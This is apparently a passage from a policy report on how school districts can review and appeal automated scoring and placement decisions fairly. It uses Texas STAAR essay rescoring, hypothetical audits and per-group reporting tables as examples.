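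A district also has its own reasons for choosing which tests to send. The state gives each school a grade from A to F, based largely on these tests, and can replace a district's elected board if a school keeps failing. A single extra point can help the school's grade if it moves a student into a higher level, but even three may do nothing for the grade if the student stays in the same level. North East ISD, a district in San Antonio, reviewed its students' scores in 2026 and decided that requesting second readings would not help its scores or ratings. That was a reasonable use of the district's money, but a parent there might still have wanted a second reading.

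There is little evidence on family income. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, told the newspaper that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. This is one principal's judgment rather than a count, but it is plausible. Even at Dallas's success rate, a parent who had to cover the fee would lose the $50 about two times in three.

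A district can make up for this, as Dallas did when it submitted the tests of 59 students at Jones's school for review. Scores rose for 22 of them, and seven went from failing to passing. Some got out of a remedial English class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. These students benefited because the district requested and paid for the reviews, so families who aren't wealthy can also gain from the Texas system.

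England's exam reviews have a similar weakness. A student who doubts a GCSE or A-level mark normally has to ask the school to request a review. The exam board charges a fee, which the school may pay or pass on to the family, and refunds it if the grade changes. Unlike in Texas, the mark can go down. English schools must at least let students appeal if they refuse to support a review, and Texas districts could do the same.

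A fair comparison between types of school should consider how many reviews succeed as well as how many are requested. Suppose independent schools request 60 reviews for every 1,000 grades and state schools request 30. The independent schools may have more money, more students just short of a university offer, or more entries in essay subjects, where markers disagree most. But if the same share of reviews succeeded in both groups, state schools would probably be leaving many mistakes uncorrected.

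There is even less evidence about language and disability, though some disabled students are clearly more exposed to these decisions. *Testimony of Kristin Woelfel* (Woelfel, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites a survey of teachers whose schools monitor students' online activity. Thirty-eight percent of all the teachers and 46 percent of special-education teachers said that the software had led the police to contact a student. Because the survey counted teachers who knew of a case, not students, it cannot give the rate for disabled students. But a school that receives few appeals from these students should not assume that they have little reason to appeal.

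### Reviewing scores without a request

Having people read every essay would be the surest way to stop relying on requests. Texas estimates that it would need at least four times as many scorers and that districts would wait longer for results. It puts the added cost at $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about $5 to $6 for each student who took a reading test in 2026, although the estimate may also cover other subjects. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers between 2023 and 2024 and saved about $9.8 million.

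The state has a reasonable case. Human readers gave many of the scores that later rose, so paying people to read every essay once would not remove the need for review. The same money could pay for second readings of the essays most likely to have the wrong score.

Texas has started to do this. Since December 2025, it has automatically had people rescore essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, the Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts in January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* requires this whenever one more point on the writing section would lift the student a level. The state began two years early, since the requirement was not due to apply until the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

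The district pays nothing for an automatic rescore, and neither the parent nor the superintendent has to request it. One district told Menchaca that it had used the change to submit tests from students who were two points away. Whether students just outside the automatic rule get a rescore therefore still depends on where they live.

#### Two schools with the same errors

Suppose Alder School and Birch School each have 1,000 essays, of which the program scored 60 too low and 40 too high. Alder's teachers read their students' essays and request 200 rescores. Birch has several new teachers and requests only 20. At both schools, 15 percent of the requests are for essays that were scored too low. Each school also has 100 students who are one point short of the next level, including 12 whose essays were scored too low. For simplicity, the people who rescore the essays are always right.

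| Method | Low scores found at Alder (of 60) | Low scores found at Birch (of 60) | High scores found at each school (of 40) | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | 30 | 3 | 0 | Errors that nobody notices or has a reason to contest |
| Automatic rescore near a cutoff | 12 | 12 | 0 | Errors further from a cutoff, however large |
| Random audit of 100 essays | 6 | 6 | 4 | Nine errors out of ten |
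| All three, if they overlap only by chance | 38 | 19 | 4 | Most of the high scores, and more of the low ones at Birch |

When scores are reviewed only on request, a wrongly low score is ten times as likely to be corrected at Alder as at Birch. A state that looked only at success rates would think its system treated the two schools equally, because the rate is 15 percent at both.

The automatic rescore treats families equally, but it can miss the worst mistakes because a large error can leave a student too far below the pass mark to qualify. For example, a student whose essay deserves an 8 but gets a 2 might end up four points below the pass mark. Nobody rereads the essay because one more point would not be enough to pass, even though the correct score would have put the student two points above the mark.

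A school can find many of these cases by comparing each student's essay score with their score on the rest of the test. A student who answers most reading questions correctly and gets a 2 on the essay may write badly, but someone should check. Reading the 20 essays with the widest gaps at each school would take 100 minutes, at five minutes each. A check like this might also have caught some of the Massachusetts essays.

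A random audit corrects few scores, but only the audit can show how often the program is wrong. It also finds scores that are too high. The school should not lower those scores, since the students did nothing wrong, but should use the errors to improve the program. If an audit finds 10 errors in 100 essays, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent, so a district should combine results from several schools before comparing groups of students.

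Rare faults need an even larger audit. If a fault affects one essay in 540, as in Massachusetts, a sample of 100 has a 17 percent chance of including an affected essay. When an audit finds a pattern, such as a run of low scores in third grade, the district should start its fallback.

At $3.75 an essay, the automatic rescore and the audit would cost $1,500 for the two schools together. Districts should pay for these before encouraging more requests, since the rescore and audit reach Birch as easily as Alder. Requests are still necessary, because a parent may know something that no sample would reveal, such as that the keyboard stopped working halfway through the essay.

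Texas already corrects scores on brief typed answers without being asked. In its 2026 annual review, experts reread these answers and gave credit for responses that the scoring rules did not cover. The Texas Tribune gives the example of a student who types "ferst" for "first." About 27,200 students gained points, roughly twice the number of reading scores raised after rescoring. However, a typed word is much easier to check than an essay.

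The state already has both a program's score and a person's score for at least a quarter of all answers. It could also publish how often the two differ for English learners, disabled students and each type of school. It would need to report randomly chosen answers separately from those it sent to people because they were difficult, and have a second person read some of the answers where the scores differ.

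### Removing the barriers

Automatic review will not cover every decision, so families still need an appeal they can use. A district can remove most of the barriers to appealing cheaply if it plans for them.

#### Fees

A school should not charge for an appeal, even if it refunds families who win. A fee discourages careless requests, but it discourages poor families most, however strong their case. Allowing one first review per decision limits the number of requests without putting poor families at a disadvantage.

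When the state charges the fee, the district should pay it. If the state billed every unsuccessful request in 2026, Texas districts paid about $2.6 million to $3.2 million, depending on how many of the 13,300 raised scores came from requests. A small district where 60 parents ask for a rescore and 40 of the scores stay the same would pay $2,000. The district should submit every parent's request, whether or not a higher score would help the school's rating, and use a teacher's reading to choose any other responses to submit.

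A state can also let parents request a review without the district deciding whether to seek one. A 2025 Texas bill, as introduced, would have given parents of students who failed a machine-graded test notice of their right to a free human rescore if they asked in writing. H.B. No. 8 instead lets districts and charter schools submit answers for rescoring, and the state pays if the score rises.

#### Language and offline routes

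The district should provide an interpreter for any call or meeting about an appeal, and should never ask the student or a sibling to interpret. A child may soften what a teacher says, or be too embarrassed to repeat it. A 30-minute call with a telephone interpreter would cost $30 at a dollar a minute. The district should also translate both the first notice and the reviewer's letter. If a translation arrives a week late, the family's time to appeal should start a week later.

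Families should be able to complete every step of a review by phone, on paper or in person. To see a child's STAAR results online, a Texas parent needs an access code printed at the bottom of the report card. Online access doesn't help a parent who never received the report card or has only a phone with a cracked screen. The school office should print the essay and the score for anyone who asks, and should take calls on at least one evening a week during the appeal period.

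#### Accommodations

Disabled parents need access to an appeal as much as disabled students do. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, public schools must communicate effectively with both. A deaf father may need a sign-language interpreter, and a mother with dyslexia may want someone to read the file aloud. On the appeal form, schools should ask what would help, without asking for a diagnosis.

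The reviewer also has to check whether the student had the right accommodations when the system produced its result. If a student who normally dictates essays had to type this one, rereading it will not help much, because even an accurate score would measure the student's typing. The school should offer a new test with the accommodation and suspend the consequences of the first one.

#### An advocate

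Mr. Okafor can explain the file and write down what a parent tells him, but he works for the district and has to be fair to both sides. Some families will want an advocate who is on their side, such as a retired teacher, a counselor from another school or a volunteer from a community group. The advocate should have had no part in the decision and should not report to anyone who did. With the parent's written permission, the advocate can read the file, help the parent decide what to say and come to the panel.

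If 60 families appeal in a term and 20 of them want an advocate for two hours each, the district needs 40 hours of advocate time, which costs $1,800 at $45 an hour. The district should offer an advocate to every family in the letter confirming the appeal, because the parents who most need one are the least likely to ask.

#### Students without an active parent

Some students have nobody at home who will open the notice. They may be in foster care, living on their own, or staying with an aunt who does not know whether she is allowed to sign. Existing rules provide a starting point. Every US district must have a liaison for homeless students, and under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act a district must assign a surrogate parent to a child who needs special education if it cannot find a parent.

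A district should extend this idea to automated decisions. It can give each of these students a named adult, such as a counselor, who gets a copy of every notice, talks to the student about it and can start an appeal. The adult should not wait for the student to object, because a 13-year-old who has changed schools three times may not see much point in arguing about a math class.

For decisions with serious consequences, staff should also phone any family that has not replied within ten school days. The parents may agree with the decision, but the letter may just as easily have gone to an old address.

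#### The same standards during a fallback

A district in a hurry may email families in English and promise translations later. In the essay-scoring example, the short notice about the fault should go out in every language on Tuesday, the day families were due to hear about it. This is possible only if the district has translated a template in advance. If the online portal is down, a recorded phone message can give the same information.

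Teachers should rescore essays in order of how much each student stands to lose, regardless of whose parents called first. Students keep their accommodations during a retest, and a family that disagrees with the teacher's score can appeal it in the usual way. Without that appeal, a student scored by a teacher would have fewer rights than one scored by the program.

### Figures to publish by student group

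A district cannot tell from the total number of appeals whether families have equal access to review. It should publish appeal figures once a year for each kind of decision.

| Figure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions, and how many went against the student | Some groups get more unfavorable decisions |
| Appeals per 100 unfavorable decisions | Some groups rarely appeal |
| Who started each appeal: parent, student, teacher or district | Families depend on staff to notice mistakes |
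| Share of decisions changed at each stage | Some groups win less often, or only after a second appeal |
| Errors found by automatic review and random audit | A group has many errors but few appeals |
| Median and longest wait | Appeals that need an interpreter take longer |
| Requests for interpreters, accommodations and advocates, and how many the district met | Families ask for help and do not get it |
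| Appeals withdrawn or abandoned | Families give up partway through |

It should break each figure down by school, family income, home language, English-learner status, disability, race and sex. Where the numbers are large enough, it should also give separate figures for students who are homeless or in foster care. *Late Applications*, a 2023 Center for Democracy & Technology report attached to Woelfel's testimony, recommends regular public reporting on how schools apply their nondiscrimination policies to technology, and naming a person responsible for compliance.

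The figures mean more in combination. Suppose a program places 200 English learners and 800 other students in a lower math class.

| | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Lower placements | 200 | 800 |
| Appeals | 4 (2%) | 80 (10%) |
| Appeals that succeeded | 3 (75%) | 32 (40%) |
| Wrong placements in a random audit of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated wrong placements in the whole group | 20 | 80 |
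| Share of wrong placements corrected by appeal | 15% | 40% |

Appeals corrected about 15 percent of the mistakes that affected English learners, compared with 40 percent for everyone else. English learners' high success rate on appeal hides this gap, and probably means that only the most obvious cases reached a reviewer. These estimates are rough because each audit covered only 100 students, and a district should look at several terms before drawing firm conclusions.

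Students in small groups need some protection from being identified. A district might withhold any figure based on fewer than ten students, but it has to check that readers cannot work out the figure from other published numbers. If it published the total of 84 appeals and the 80 from other students, anyone could subtract to find the missing 4. Combining three years of figures is usually better than leaving a group out. District staff should still look at the unpublished numbers, since a problem that affects only six children still needs attention.

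If a group appeals much less often than others and the audit finds just as many errors for that group, the district can respond as it would to unequal opt-outs, starting with phone calls to families. If the gap is still there a year later, a person should review every lower placement before it takes effect. Reviewing the 1,000 placements in this example would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each and cost $11,250.
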